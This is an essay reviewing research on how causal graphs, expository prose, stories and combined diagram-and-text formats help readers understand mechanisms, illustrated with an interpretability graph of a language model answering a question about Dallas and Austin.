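Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information helps people on unfamiliar topics and hurts them on familiar ones, where they have to reconcile it with what they already believe. This is plausible, but the diabetes graph was deliberately simpler than the weight graph, which may explain part of the difference. The weight question also left little room for improvement, since nearly nine in ten people got it right unaided. But this can't fully explain the result, because in the fourth experiment causal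 information also lowered accuracy on a question about retirement savings, from 70.3 to 58.0 per cent. The benefit for novices was less consistent. On a different diabetes question in that experiment, causal information did not improve accuracy among people without the disease.

The fourth experiment also included three problems about invented systems, about which participants could have no prior beliefs. All participants got the causal information, either as text or as a graph, so these problems are the most direct test here of which format helps people choose an intervention.

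| Problem | Correct with text | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Which switches make a conveyor belt go fastest? | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| Which lights make a robot play the most music? | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Which alien's mind should someone zap to put a thought in Ogg's? | 78.6% | 70.2% |

The first difference is not significant, but the other two are, and they point in opposite directions. In the robot problem, two robots each responded differently to the colours of light, so people had to pick out the links that mattered for one of them, which a graph makes easier.

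In the alien problem, a thought passes along a chain from one mind to the next 90 per cent of the time. Zapping Ker, the alien just before Ogg, has a 90 per cent chance of success. Zapping Vop, who comes before Ker, has only a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance. People with the graph chose Vop more often than people with text (23.4 compared with 16.6 per cent). Perhaps the graph drew their attention to the start of the chain and away from the losses at each step. This is only one problem, but the result fits the earlier finding that little is lost by describing a chain in prose.

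In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) replicated the harmful effect with 337 people, who answered four questions about health and money. They got 61.6 per cent right with no causal information, 53.5 per cent with text and 50.1 per cent with a graph of the same content. Again, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and graph.

When participants explained their choices, many brought in considerations that were in neither the graph nor the text, such as side effects or how hard a diet is to keep up. One question asked how a man with high blood pressure could reduce his risk of diabetes, and the correct answer was to take medication. A participant who disagreed wrote, "Frankly, I feel that we're overmedicating people". This person may have understood the causal information, so a wrong answer in these experiments can mean either that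 someone misread the graph or that they weighed it against something else. Participants who saw a graph and said they had relied only on the information provided tended to be the most accurate.

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, found that adding even one or two nodes to a simple causal diagram made people's decisions worse. Highlighting the relevant path in a complex diagram worked about as well as showing only that path. But Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objects that the extra nodes in such studies were only clutter, and that the wrong options were often so implausible that people could reject them without knowing the causal mechanism.

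Müller therefore chose a topic few people know about, the trimming of horses' hooves. In a Dresden laboratory, 47 people each worked through five hoof problems, such as an infection called thrush. Each problem had six possible treatments. One removed only the symptom, for example by disinfecting the infected spot. Others dealt with a cause near the problem, for example by shortening an overgrown part of the hoof wall. An "indirect" treatment acted on a different part of the hoof, earlier in the causal chain. Another treatment was useless, and one made things worse. The amount of causal information varied between problems, and the table shows how often people chose two of the treatments as the best.

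| Causal information | Chose to treat the symptom | Chose the indirect treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4% |
| Whether each treatment helps or harms | 38% | 2% |
| The same, plus one key step | 47% | 11% |
| The full chain of steps | 47% | 19% |
| The full chain within a larger graph | 47% | 23% |

Showing people only whether each treatment helps or harms was enough for them to tell the good treatments from the bad. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average rating of the harmful treatment fell from −1.6 to −4.6. The detailed graphs made people more willing to choose the indirect treatment, but almost half of those who saw the whole chain still preferred to treat the symptom. Some said afterwards that they chose the one-step treatment because it was most directly linked to the problem. Müller also concedes that people may have considered disinfection necessary regardless of what else the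 horse needed.

The larger graphs had 18 to 20 nodes, so extra nodes don't always make decisions worse. But the experiment compared only diagrams, so the results are evidence about how much detail a diagram should contain, not about whether prose would have worked better.

These studies give little reason to think that people choose interventions better from a graph than from a text with the same content. The robot problem is the clearest evidence that they do, and it resembles path tracing because people had to find the relevant links among several others.

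### Answering a counterfactual

None of these studies tested counterfactual questions. The results for interventions may not carry over to them, because a counterfactual requires an extra step.

Suppose the conveyor belt has a red switch and a green switch, and each adds 1 metre per minute to its speed. Other conditions, such as the load, add an amount that varies from day to day and averages 2. If we intervene tomorrow so that only the red switch is on, the best prediction is 1 + 2 = 3 metres per minute. Now suppose that both switches were on yesterday and the belt moved at 5 metres per minute. The switches contributed 2, so yesterday's other conditions must have contributed 3. If the green switch had been off, the speed would have been 1 + 3 = 4 metres per minute.

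Both questions use the same causal graph, with an arrow from each switch to the speed. For the counterfactual, the reader also has to work out what was special about yesterday and keep it fixed while changing the switch. The arrows don't show that, or how the causes combine. A graph might still help people keep track of what to change and what to keep fixed. To test this, an experiment would have to give the graph group and the text group the same numbers.

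The closest question to a counterfactual in these studies is one that Kleinberg and colleagues asked about a woman with type 2 diabetes who feels hot and shaky after a long run and a big breakfast. To recommend a sugary drink, people first had to work out from her symptoms that her blood sugar was low. Counterfactual reasoning also starts by inferring a cause from what happened, but the researchers then asked what she should do now, not how she would have felt if she had skipped the run.

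Counterfactuals are unusually easy to test in neural networks. Researchers can rerun the same prompt and change only one group of features, so they don't have to infer any hidden conditions. For example, they can remove the model's "Texas" features and see whether it still answers "Austin". A reader who has only the published graph has to predict the result from the arrows.

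## When does a story convey a mechanism better than an exposition?

Most of the prose in the causal-graph experiments was expository, stating which variables affect which. Writers often explain difficult subjects to general readers by telling a story instead. This should work for mechanisms, since a story consists largely of causes and effects.

### How readers connect the events of a story

In the 1980s, the psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek proposed that readers understand a story by building a network of its causes. Each event is a node, and a link joins two events if one helped cause the other. *Causal reasoning in the comprehension of simple narrative texts* describes comprehension as a kind of problem solving, in which the reader has to find a series of causal links from the opening of the text to its final outcome.

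Take a very short story:

> Ana had a flat tyre. Grit had jammed the valve in her red pump, so she could not inflate the tyre. She walked to the station and missed her train.

Ana's walk has three causal links. She walked because the tyre was flat and because she could not inflate it, and walking made her miss the train. The pump's colour is not linked to any of these events. Trabasso and van den Broek found that people recall events with more causal connections better and judge them more important, so readers should remember the walk and forget that the pump was red. People also remember events on the path from opening to outcome better than events off it.

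In *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, Lorch contrasts this network with a simpler model in which readers store a chain that links each part of the text only to its neighbours. A chain would miss the link between the flat tyre and the walk, because the jammed valve comes between them. Even a simple story can have 17 states and events joined by 23 causal or enabling links, seven more than a chain would have.

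The network has the same form as a causal graph, but the reader has to build it. The theory doesn't require a hero, so if causal links are what matter, an exposition that makes them equally clear should work as well as a story.

### The average advantage of stories

*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles, with 78 samples and 33,078 people. On average, people remembered and understood narratives better than expository texts (*g* = 0.55, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). At that effect size, a randomly chosen narrative reader would outscore a randomly chosen exposition reader about 65 per cent of the time. The advantage was 0.72 for memory and 0.48 for comprehension, but the difference was not significant.

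The results varied greatly. About 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between results rather than sampling error, and none of the seven study characteristics that Mar and colleagues examined explained it. About three-quarters of the 33,078 people also come from a single article on a reading test, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the total.

Less precise studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. This pattern was clear for memory but not for comprehension. Mar and colleagues also obtained two unpublished data sets. In all six comparisons from those data sets, people did slightly better with the exposition.

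Clinton, Taylor and colleagues, in *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, independently analysed questions that require inference and found a smaller advantage for narratives (*g* = 0.36). *Incidental Learning from Science Journalism* (2025) compared narrative articles with the usual news format, which puts the most important information first. Readers of the narratives were less interested after the first paragraph, which is a risk if they are free to stop reading, but more interested for the rest of the article.

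The average does not show that a mechanism is easier to learn from a story, because most narratives are about people pursuing goals, and readers already know a great deal about people. Mar and colleagues give the example of a character whose friends don't invite them to a party. Readers can infer that the character will feel hurt. Few readers could fill in a missing step about an inlet valve so easily, and turning the explanation into a story would not give them the knowledge they need to do it. Mar and colleagues also warn against forcing all information into narrative form.

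Eight of the studies in their analysis tried to give both texts the same content. The average advantage for narratives in those studies was 0.57, almost the same as in the rest. But the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 1.27, which includes both no advantage and a very large one.

### The same content in both forms

In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko (2007) gave each of 90 university students one of three texts of about 370 words on a real mechanism, the circulation of the blood. In the story, a man called Alex shrinks himself with a machine and gets sucked into a woman's body. He travels through her heart and blood vessels until she breathes him out, clinging to a molecule of carbon dioxide. The "sequential" exposition followed the blood around the body without Alex, and the "topical" exposition had separate paragraphs on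 the heart, the blood vessels and the blood.

The students took a test on the circulatory system, studied their text for five minutes, wrote down what they remembered, and then took the same test again.

| Text | Improvement, as a share of the possible improvement | Recall of content that all three texts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 17% | 38% |
| Sequential exposition | 20% | 42% |
| Topical exposition | 18% | 41% |

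None of these differences is significant. Readers of the story recalled more of its sentences (51 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for each exposition), but they recalled no more of the shared content, so the extra material may have been mostly about Alex.

However, how much people learned from each text depended on their prior knowledge. They learned most from the story if they had scored about 4 out of 40 on the first test, and most from the sequential exposition if they had scored about 11.

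Wolfe and Mienko also describe four earlier studies that compared stories and expositions with matched content. Roller and Schreiner found no difference between the two, and neither did Cunningham and Gall, whose texts were over 40 pages long. In Hartley's study, people recalled more from the exposition. In Alvermann, Hynd and Qian's study, people were better at applying what they had read in an exposition, but did equally well with either form on true-or-false questions.

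In *Lost in narrative?*, Golke, Hagen and Wittwer (2019) ran two more experiments, with 63 and 70 university students. Putting conceptual material into a storyline either worsened comprehension or made no difference, and it often led students to overestimate how much they had understood. The overestimation is surprising because readers usually judge their understanding of narratives more accurately than their understanding of expositions, according to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*. Golke and colleagues suggest that a storyline prompts people to read as they would read fiction, which distracts them from the concepts.

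None of these six studies found that people learned more from the story overall. Mar and colleagues' average for matched content may be too high, because their data include only two of the six. With the other four added to their eight, at least a dozen studies have tried to match content. Not all of them are about scientific mechanisms, and Wolfe and Mienko's is the clearest test of one.

Stories may still help people retell a whole account. Romero, Paris and Brem, in *Children's Comprehension and Local-to-Global Recall of Narrative and Expository Texts*, found that 32 fourth-grade pupils retold more of a narrative than of an exposition, although they understood local details equally well. The case for a story is therefore probably strongest when the reader knows very little and the mechanism is itself a sequence of events, like the path of the blood.

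### The Dallas circuit as a story

The Dallas circuit is a worse fit, as this version shows:

> Someone asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model first had to work out which state Dallas was in. It identified Texas, then found the capital of Texas and answered "Austin."

Some of this order is real, because the "Texas" features depend on the "Dallas" features. But the story also puts "Texas" before "capital", while the graph has no arrow between them, so neither has to come first. Someone who had read only the story might expect the "capital" features to stay inactive if researchers suppressed "Texas", but nothing in the graph suggests that they would.

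Readers may also remember a false order from a story. When Wolfe and Mienko's students wrote down what they remembered, those who had read the story departed from the text's order slightly less often than those who had read an exposition, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

The words "wanted", "remembered" and "look for" can also mislead readers about what the model will do. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". A person who wanted the capital of the state containing Dallas would not give that answer, because Dallas is not in California. A reader who takes the intentions literally could therefore easily get this prediction wrong, but would probably get it right by thinking of features that promote other features.

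The story leaves out the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues concluded operates alongside the route through "Texas". The direct route doesn't fit the plot because the whole story is about working out the state, and that step is unnecessary if "Dallas" already leads to "Austin". The writer could add "Meanwhile, Dallas had also reminded the model of Austin", but readers might take this for a backup plan or a repetition.

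Trabasso and van den Broek's account suggests why readers would not notice the omission of the direct route, which adds a link to the network but no new event. Without it, an unbroken series of causes still connects the question to the answer, so readers looking for such a series have no reason to suspect a gap.

The omission matters when someone intervenes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through "Texas" adds 3 units of support for "Austin" and the direct route adds 1. Suppressing the "Texas" features would leave 1 unit, but someone who knew only the story would expect none.

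An exposition can avoid this problem in two sentences: "Two routes lead from 'Dallas' to 'Austin' at the same time. One goes through 'Texas', and the other is direct." Here the order of the sentences doesn't imply an order of events.

### Turning feature scores into narratives

Researchers have tried something similar with simpler machine-learning models, often starting from a method called SHAP, which scores how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. These inputs are also called "features", but here the word means facts such as a house's size, not patterns inside a network. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. They don't describe the steps between the inputs and the prediction, so for the Dallas prompt they might show that the words "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but they could not reveal the "Texas" step.

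*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn scores for each feature's effect on a prediction into prose. In one example, a house's 2,090 square feet of living space had a score of 16,382, which the text described as adding about $16,400 to the predicted price. A language model then graded each text for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a word count determined its conciseness score. These grades measure the quality of the text, not what readers prefer or understand. The team also found that the model was more likely to introduce errors as they added guidelines to control the style, according to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*.

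Zytek and colleagues call these texts narratives, but a sentence about square feet and prices has no characters or sequence of events. Most work of this kind compares prose with charts or numbers, so it provides little evidence about how stories compare with expositions.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, came closer to storytelling and measured preference and comprehension. They asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why a model had made each prediction. Members of the public found the stories convincing 93 per cent of the time. In a separate survey, 68 people answered questions about loan decisions, sometimes from a story and sometimes from a SHAP chart.

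| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The first two differences are significant. But GPT-4 had been instructed to end each story with a summary, which probably made the first question much easier. The second question is better evidence of understanding because it requires a prediction, and the advantage there was 16 points. When people had to make the loan decision themselves, they agreed with the model 44.1 per cent of the time with either format.

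The stories also included invented details. One described a loan applicant as living in his own house, although the data showed that he rented. Another said that a pupil had "been going through a challenging time" and described the pupil's extra classes as an effort to improve. Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong.

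Coherence is a poor guide to whether such a text reflects the model's calculations. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) had language models grade 660 explanations and found that quality depended far more on which language model wrote the explanation than on whether it was given SHAP or similar scores. The language models could write coherent explanations from the context alone.

Other recent studies measured reactions or decisions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts with and without an AI-written explanation. With the explanation, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. This measures whether people felt they understood the model, and the study did not test whether they did.

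In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested readers on tasks using forecasts of a household's electricity use, but the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Adding a written account of the SHAP scores did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, which included predicting how the forecast would respond to changed inputs. A text about the wrong forecast raised the readers' confidence about as much as the right text did, although the increase from the wrong text just missed significance. When the researchers corrupted the inputs, the readers recognised 30 per cent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without the text and 15 per cent with it.

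Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar problem in 320 people who judged, for example, whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw its written justification, which did not draw on SHAP scores. The justifications did not make people's decisions more accurate. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

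## How should a diagram and text about the same mechanism be combined?

A written explanation of a model usually accompanies a chart or graph rather than replacing it. Having both doesn't always help readers. The Dutch pupils who studied only a causal diagram recalled more than those who also had the text. Whether the combination helps depends on what each form contributes and how easily readers can move between them.

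### Three reasons to use both

*The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning* (Ainsworth, 2014) describes three functions that combining representations can serve. Its main example is a computer simulation of a moving car, with an animation, number displays, and graphs of distance, velocity and acceleration over time.

A diagram and text can *complement* each other, either because they contain different information or because they make different inferences easy. Ainsworth describes an experiment in which people learned to operate a simple device from verbal rules, a table or a diagram. Those who studied the table or diagram found a faulty component faster, but those who studied the rules found misaligned switches faster. Someone with both a diagram and text can use whichever suits the question, without needing to relate the two.

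One form can also *constrain* how people interpret the other. Beginners often think a flat line on a velocity graph means the car has stopped, and an animation of the car still moving can show them that this is wrong. A sentence can stop a reader from taking an arrow in a causal graph to mean "comes next". This only works if the reader realises that both forms are about the same thing.

Finally, readers can *construct* a deeper understanding by comparing the two. The slope of the distance graph at any moment equals the height of the velocity graph, and a student who sees why has learned something about rates of change in general. Evidence for this benefit is harder to find, because novices often don't make the comparison. In an optics study Ainsworth cites, adding ray diagrams to simulated objects helped students with difficult concepts but not with simple mechanisms.

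Readers have to learn what the words or marks in each added form mean. If the forms are meant to constrain interpretation or construct deeper understanding, readers must also work out how one maps onto the other. With a 22-node graph and a page of commentary, they might have to find the right node for dozens of phrases. Ainsworth therefore recommends using the fewest representations needed.

### Putting words next to the part they describe

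Suppose a drawing of a bicycle pump has numbers on its parts and a key at the bottom of the page. The text says that raising the handle lifts the piston, opens the inlet valve and closes the outlet valve. To find the inlet valve, a reader has to look it up in the key, remember that it is number 4, and find the 4 on the drawing. Doing this for all four parts takes eight searches. If the names are on the parts, the reader needs only four searches and has no numbers to remember.

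Cognitive load theory predicts that the extra searching will use up working memory the reader needs to understand the pump. People learn less when related words and pictures are far apart, a finding called the *split-attention effect*. Mayer calls the corresponding design rule *spatial contiguity*.

*Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022), the largest summary of this research, combined 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies. Placing words near the matching part of a picture improved learning by an average of *g* = 0.63 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.71). With an effect of that size, a random reader of the integrated version would outscore a random reader of the separated version about 67 per cent of the time. The 2026 review *Evidence-based teaching* gives the same effect size.

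But the 0.63 comes from a meta-analysis published in 2018, and several later experiments found no effect. In *The influence of spatial distance and signaling on the split-attention effect*, Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020) used a picture and a 73-word text about car brakes that other researchers had used in 2012 to find the effect. Students who saw the text inside the picture did no better on retention or transfer than those who saw it separately, and reported no less mental effort. In another experiment, with 107 students, changing the gap between text and picture from 10 pixels to 410 made no difference to transfer or effort.

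The brake text may have been too simple for layout to matter. Noetel and colleagues report that putting related words and pictures together had an average effect of 0.78 when learners had to connect many elements and 0.28 when the material was simple. However, *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (Zhang, de Koning and Paas, 2024) found no effect of layout when 146 students studied a harder topic, the filtering units of the kidney. Earlier experiments had found an effect on a page slightly larger than A3 but not on A4, perhaps because crowding on the smaller page cancelled the benefit, but Zhang and colleagues found none at either size.

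It is also unclear whether working memory explains the effect when it occurs. In *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, moving two cards of symbols further apart slowed people down and increased the load on their memory, but distance made no difference in a lesson on the nervous system. *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle?* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2020) reviewed studies that measured load. Noetel and colleagues take that review as evidence that placing text near a diagram reduces load, while Zhang and colleagues say most of the studies in it failed to confirm this.

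Most of the failed replications come from one research group in Rotterdam. In *Spatial proximity effects on cognitive processing of multimedia learning among college students* (2025), students answered more accurately when the text was near the picture. Labels on the parts are still the best default, since none of these experiments gives a reason to use a distant key. But the benefit for a typical reader is probably smaller than 0.63, especially for readers who set their own pace. Across all the design principles Noetel and colleagues examined, the average effect was 0.41 when the lesson set the pace and 0.27 when learners did.

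### Cues and repetition

When an explanation is too long to fit on the diagram, a writer can use *signalling*, adding cues that direct the reader's attention. For example, the writer could print the word "piston" in the same colour as the piston in the drawing, or refer to "the valve at the bottom left".

Noetel and colleagues give an average effect of 0.43 for signalling, from 209 results. This includes cues such as a laser pointer or a highlighted sentence, which don't necessarily connect words to a picture. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016), in *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning*, looked only at cues that do. They combined 45 comparisons with 2,464 participants and found a correlation of *r* = 0.17 between having the cues and doing better on tests of comprehension and transfer. For groups of equal size, this converts to

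*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35.

The cues mainly helped people who knew little about the subject, but they don't always help. Cammeraat and colleagues also matched the colours of words and brake parts, which did not improve transfer.

In the split-attention experiments, the reader needs both the words and the picture, but a sentence is *redundant* if it only repeats what the reader can already understand from the diagram. Moving that sentence closer to the diagram doesn't make it more useful, so according to cognitive load theory, it should be removed.

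*Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (Trypke, Stebner and Wirth, 2023) reviews 63 studies of redundancy, 11 of which combined pictures with written text. In five of the 11, researchers compared a picture alone with the same picture plus text that repeated it. People learned more from the picture alone in four of these. In the fifth, the text improved memory but made no significant difference to transfer. The review does not calculate an average effect. Noetel and colleagues' average for redundancy, a small benefit of 0.15, does not apply here because it comes from studies in which people heard and read the same words.

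Four out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four studies come from two papers, published in 1991 and 1993, and Trypke and colleagues usually had to take the original researchers' word that the text and picture overlapped. Cutting a sentence that repeats a self-explanatory diagram is reasonable, but a beginner may not understand the diagram without it.

Repeating a few words of the explanation on the diagram can help people remember it. In a 2008 study by Mayer and Johnson, students watched slides with diagrams while a recorded voice explained them. For some students, each slide also had two or three of the spoken words printed beside the relevant part of the diagram. These students did better on a retention test (*d* = 0.47 and 0.70 in two experiments) but not on a transfer test. The labels probably helped by showing them where to look. The study used speech, so it is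 only indirect evidence about labels that repeat words from a written text.

### Do readers connect the two forms unprompted?

Readers often start with the text and give the pictures much less attention. In *Integrative processing of text and multiple maps in multimedia learning*, Morita and Fukuya (2025) tracked the eyes of 36 university students as they studied pages about fictional islands. Each page had four paragraphs and five maps, and the students had five minutes to read it. In the first minute, they spent an average of 36 seconds on the text and 9 on the maps. Over all five minutes, the averages were 142 seconds for the text and 78 for the maps.

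The students matched paragraphs with maps to some extent without being told to. Their eyes moved between text and maps about 64 times on average, and 36 of these moves were between a paragraph and a map on the same topic.

However, students who moved between text and maps more often did not understand the material significantly better. Comprehension correlated with the total time students spent on the maps (*r* = 0.56) and with how often they looked from one map to another (*r* = 0.45). Several earlier studies did find that people who looked back and forth between text and pictures learned more. These findings are all correlations, so they don't show that making someone look at a picture longer would improve their understanding. Students who understand maps well may look at them longer because they find them more useful.

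Readers can look at both a diagram and its text without understanding how they relate. Ainsworth describes research in which expert chemists moved easily between diagrams, text and instrument readings, while students concentrated on the surface features of one form at a time. Even software that updates one representation when the learner changes another has helped less than its designers hoped.

A more direct approach is to ask readers to connect the text and diagram themselves. A *self-explanation prompt* asks them to explain in their own words, for example, which part of the drawing a sentence describes and why that part moves. Ainsworth reports that these prompts, and tasks that make learners combine text and diagram, typically improve learning, although the benefit often depends on what the learner already knows. In studies of a simulation about turning forces, students learned more about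 the subject with this kind of support, but there was little evidence that they could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

*A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research*, which Hendrick describes, found that self-explanation had one of the largest effects of any design principle. Mayer's experiments included games and simulations as well as text with diagrams, so the result is not specific to prompts that ask readers to connect a sentence to a part shown in the diagram. Still, it suggests that a good question may help readers more than another paragraph of explanation.

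### Dividing up the Dallas circuit

The Dallas circuit is small enough to show how a writer might apply these points. The graph below is the earlier four-node version with the direct route added. Both versions leave out the "say a capital" features.

```
                             capital
                                |
                                v
Dallas ------> Texas -----> say Austin
   |                            ^
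   +------- direct route -------+
```

The diagram can show the parts and the links between them, because readers may want to trace the links in either direction. The text should cover what readers can't get from the diagram.

| Fact | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The four groups of features | Labels on the graph | Readers don't need a key |
| Which groups directly influence which | Arrows | Readers can find causes and effects in one place |
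| What an arrow means | Text | Arrows have several common meanings |
| Both routes from "Dallas" operate at once | Text | One route could be a backup |
| Why there is no arrow from "capital" to "Texas" | Text | The link could be missing because nobody tested it |
| How the influences on "say Austin" combine | Text | The arrows don't specify a rule |
| Which prompt and model the graph describes | Text | Readers might assume it applies more widely |

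The text could then be:

> This graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered one prompt about Dallas. An arrow means one group of features directly strengthens another. "Dallas" affects "say Austin" through "Texas" (middle row) and directly (bottom arrow) at the same time. When researchers suppressed "capital" (top), "say Austin" weakened but "Texas" stayed largely unchanged, so there is no arrow from "capital" to "Texas". These tests do not show exactly how the three influences on "say Austin" combine.

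Each sentence about a part uses the graph's name for it, and gives its position where readers might otherwise have to search. If the text used "the state representation" instead of "Texas", readers would have to work out that they are the same. The first sentence constrains how readers interpret every arrow. It also directs them to the graph immediately, which may help if they tend to begin with the text.

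The text leaves out "'Dallas' activates 'Texas', which activates 'say Austin'", because readers can see that from two of the arrows. Without that sentence, the text doesn't explain the mechanism on its own, so keeping the text next to the graph is more important. Someone who can't see the graph, such as a blind reader, would need a fuller version of the text.

The evidence is strongest for putting the names on the nodes and for adding cues that link phrases to parts of the diagram, although both failed to help in some experiments. The case for cutting the repeated sentence is weaker because it depends on a few old studies and on readers being able to follow the graph. It is reasonable to explain in the text how causes combine, since arrows can't show this, but none of these studies tested whether that division improves learning. They also didn't test whether it helps to keep the five sentences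 below the graph instead of attaching each one to an arrow. Keeping them below leaves the drawing uncluttered, but readers have to look further.

The writer could finish with a self-explanation prompt that requires both the diagram and the text: "If researchers suppressed 'Texas', which influences on 'say Austin' would remain, and would they be enough for the model to answer 'Austin'?" Readers can see from the graph that "capital" and the direct route would remain. They need the text to realise that they can't answer the second part, because it depends on how the influences combine.

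## How do the reader's expertise and task change the answer?

One of the sentences below the Dallas graph explains what an arrow means. First-time readers need that sentence, but someone who reads these graphs every week already knows what the arrows mean and may do better without it.

The *expertise reversal effect* is the finding that what helps novices can be useless, or even harmful, to people who know more. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller demonstrated it by training novices until they no longer needed explanations.

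### Training people out of needing the text

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes a 1998 study in which trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams. Some trainees saw explanations printed inside the diagram, and others saw the diagram alone. Novices learned far more with the text. The researchers then gave everyone intensive training in the subject, and the advantage of the text shrank. After more training, people learned more from the diagram alone and rated it as easier.

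The second study, published in 2000, used a chart that machinists read to find how fast a drill or lathe should turn. For bronze, for example, a machinist looks up the recommended range of cutting speeds in a table and picks the diagonal line for the lowest available speed in that range. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller gave inexperienced apprentices the chart with written explanations, spoken explanations, both, or neither. The apprentices found the chart alone the hardest to understand. Spoken explanations worked better than written ones, but this advantage disappeared when the apprentices got both.

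After two training sessions, the advantage of the spoken explanations had disappeared. After another session, the apprentices who had only the chart did better on a multiple-choice test than those who also heard the explanations.

The table gives the effect sizes (*d*) for adding the explanations. A negative number means that people learned more from the diagram alone.

| Material | Novices | After training |
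|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams, test of operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 (17 people) | −0.44 (30 people) |
| Wiring diagrams, test of fault-finding | 1.89 (17 people) | −0.88 (30 people) |
| Machine chart with spoken explanations | 1.18 (30 people) | −0.62 (38 people) |

These groups are small. If the 30 trained people were split evenly, the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.44 runs from roughly −1.2 to 0.3, so that result alone doesn't show that the text did harm. The interval around −0.88 barely excludes zero. The overall change from a very large benefit to no benefit or harm is much harder to attribute to chance.

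Kalyuga's description of the machine-chart experiment in *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (2000) shows two other limitations. The spoken version also had step headings, animations and highlighting, which the chart-only version lacked, so speech may not have been the only thing that hindered the apprentices. In the last stage, both versions stayed on the screen for exactly 45 seconds, the time needed to play all the explanations. The apprentices could not skip ahead as they could have with a printed caption, and Kalyuga recommends letting experienced learners turn spoken explanations off.

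"Expert" has a narrow meaning in this research. The trainees had a few weeks of practice on one kind of task, and Kalyuga says that, by this definition, preschool children can be experts at folding paper. A researcher might therefore quickly become an expert reader of attribution graphs, long before understanding language models well.

### Why knowledge can make an explanation worse

Kalyuga explains the reversal in terms of working memory. Novices have no stored knowledge to guide them, so without an explanation they search by trial and error, which uses up the working memory they need for learning. An apprentice who has used the chart many times already knows that the next step is to pick a diagonal line. When a voice says so, the apprentice has to match the instruction to a plan they already had, which takes effort without teaching them anything.

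Text can therefore be redundant even if it adds something that isn't in the diagram. For example, the sentence about arrows in the Dallas text tells some readers only what they already know. A writer can't tell whether it is redundant without knowing who will read it.

The trainees' ratings support this account, since the trainees found the explained version easier as novices and the plain diagram easier after training. But another possibility is that gaps in an explanation help knowledgeable readers by making them think harder. McNamara and colleagues suggested this in 1996, after giving people a science text with either full explanations or gaps that readers had to fill in. On questions that required inference or problem solving, readers who knew little about the topic did better with the full version and knowledgeable readers did better with the gaps.

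The two accounts imply different advice for writers. If the problem is load, the writer should cut what experts already know. If experts benefit from effort, the writer could also leave out some steps that experts don't know but can work out. In either case, an expert may want the full text for looking things up. Both groups in McNamara's study did better with the full version on questions about what the text stated.

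### How large is the effect, and how much of it concerns diagrams?

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 176 results from 60 studies. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, people with little prior knowledge learned more with more support (*d* = 0.505), and people with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less (*d* = −0.428). With effects of this size, a random novice with more support would outscore a random novice with less about 64 per cent of the time, and a random expert with less support would outscore one with more about 62 per cent of the time. The benefit of more support to novices is much smaller than in Kalyuga's early experiments, while the harm to experts is close to the smallest of the early results. The new estimates are more reliable because they come from nearly 6,000 people.

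The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few studies covered primary-school children. The eLearning Coach reports that giving help to novices mattered more than withholding it from experts. The gap is small (0.505 versus 0.428), but it gives a writer with a mixed audience some reason to keep the explanation.

"Support" includes much more than text beside a diagram. Only seven of the 26 studies or series of studies tabulated in Kalyuga's 2007 review compare words with pictures or diagrams, or add one to the other, and none of the seven compares a diagram with prose that has the same content. The rest concern other kinds of help, such as worked examples, glossaries, lesson pace or hypertext structure. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that experts need less help, but weak evidence about which format they should get.

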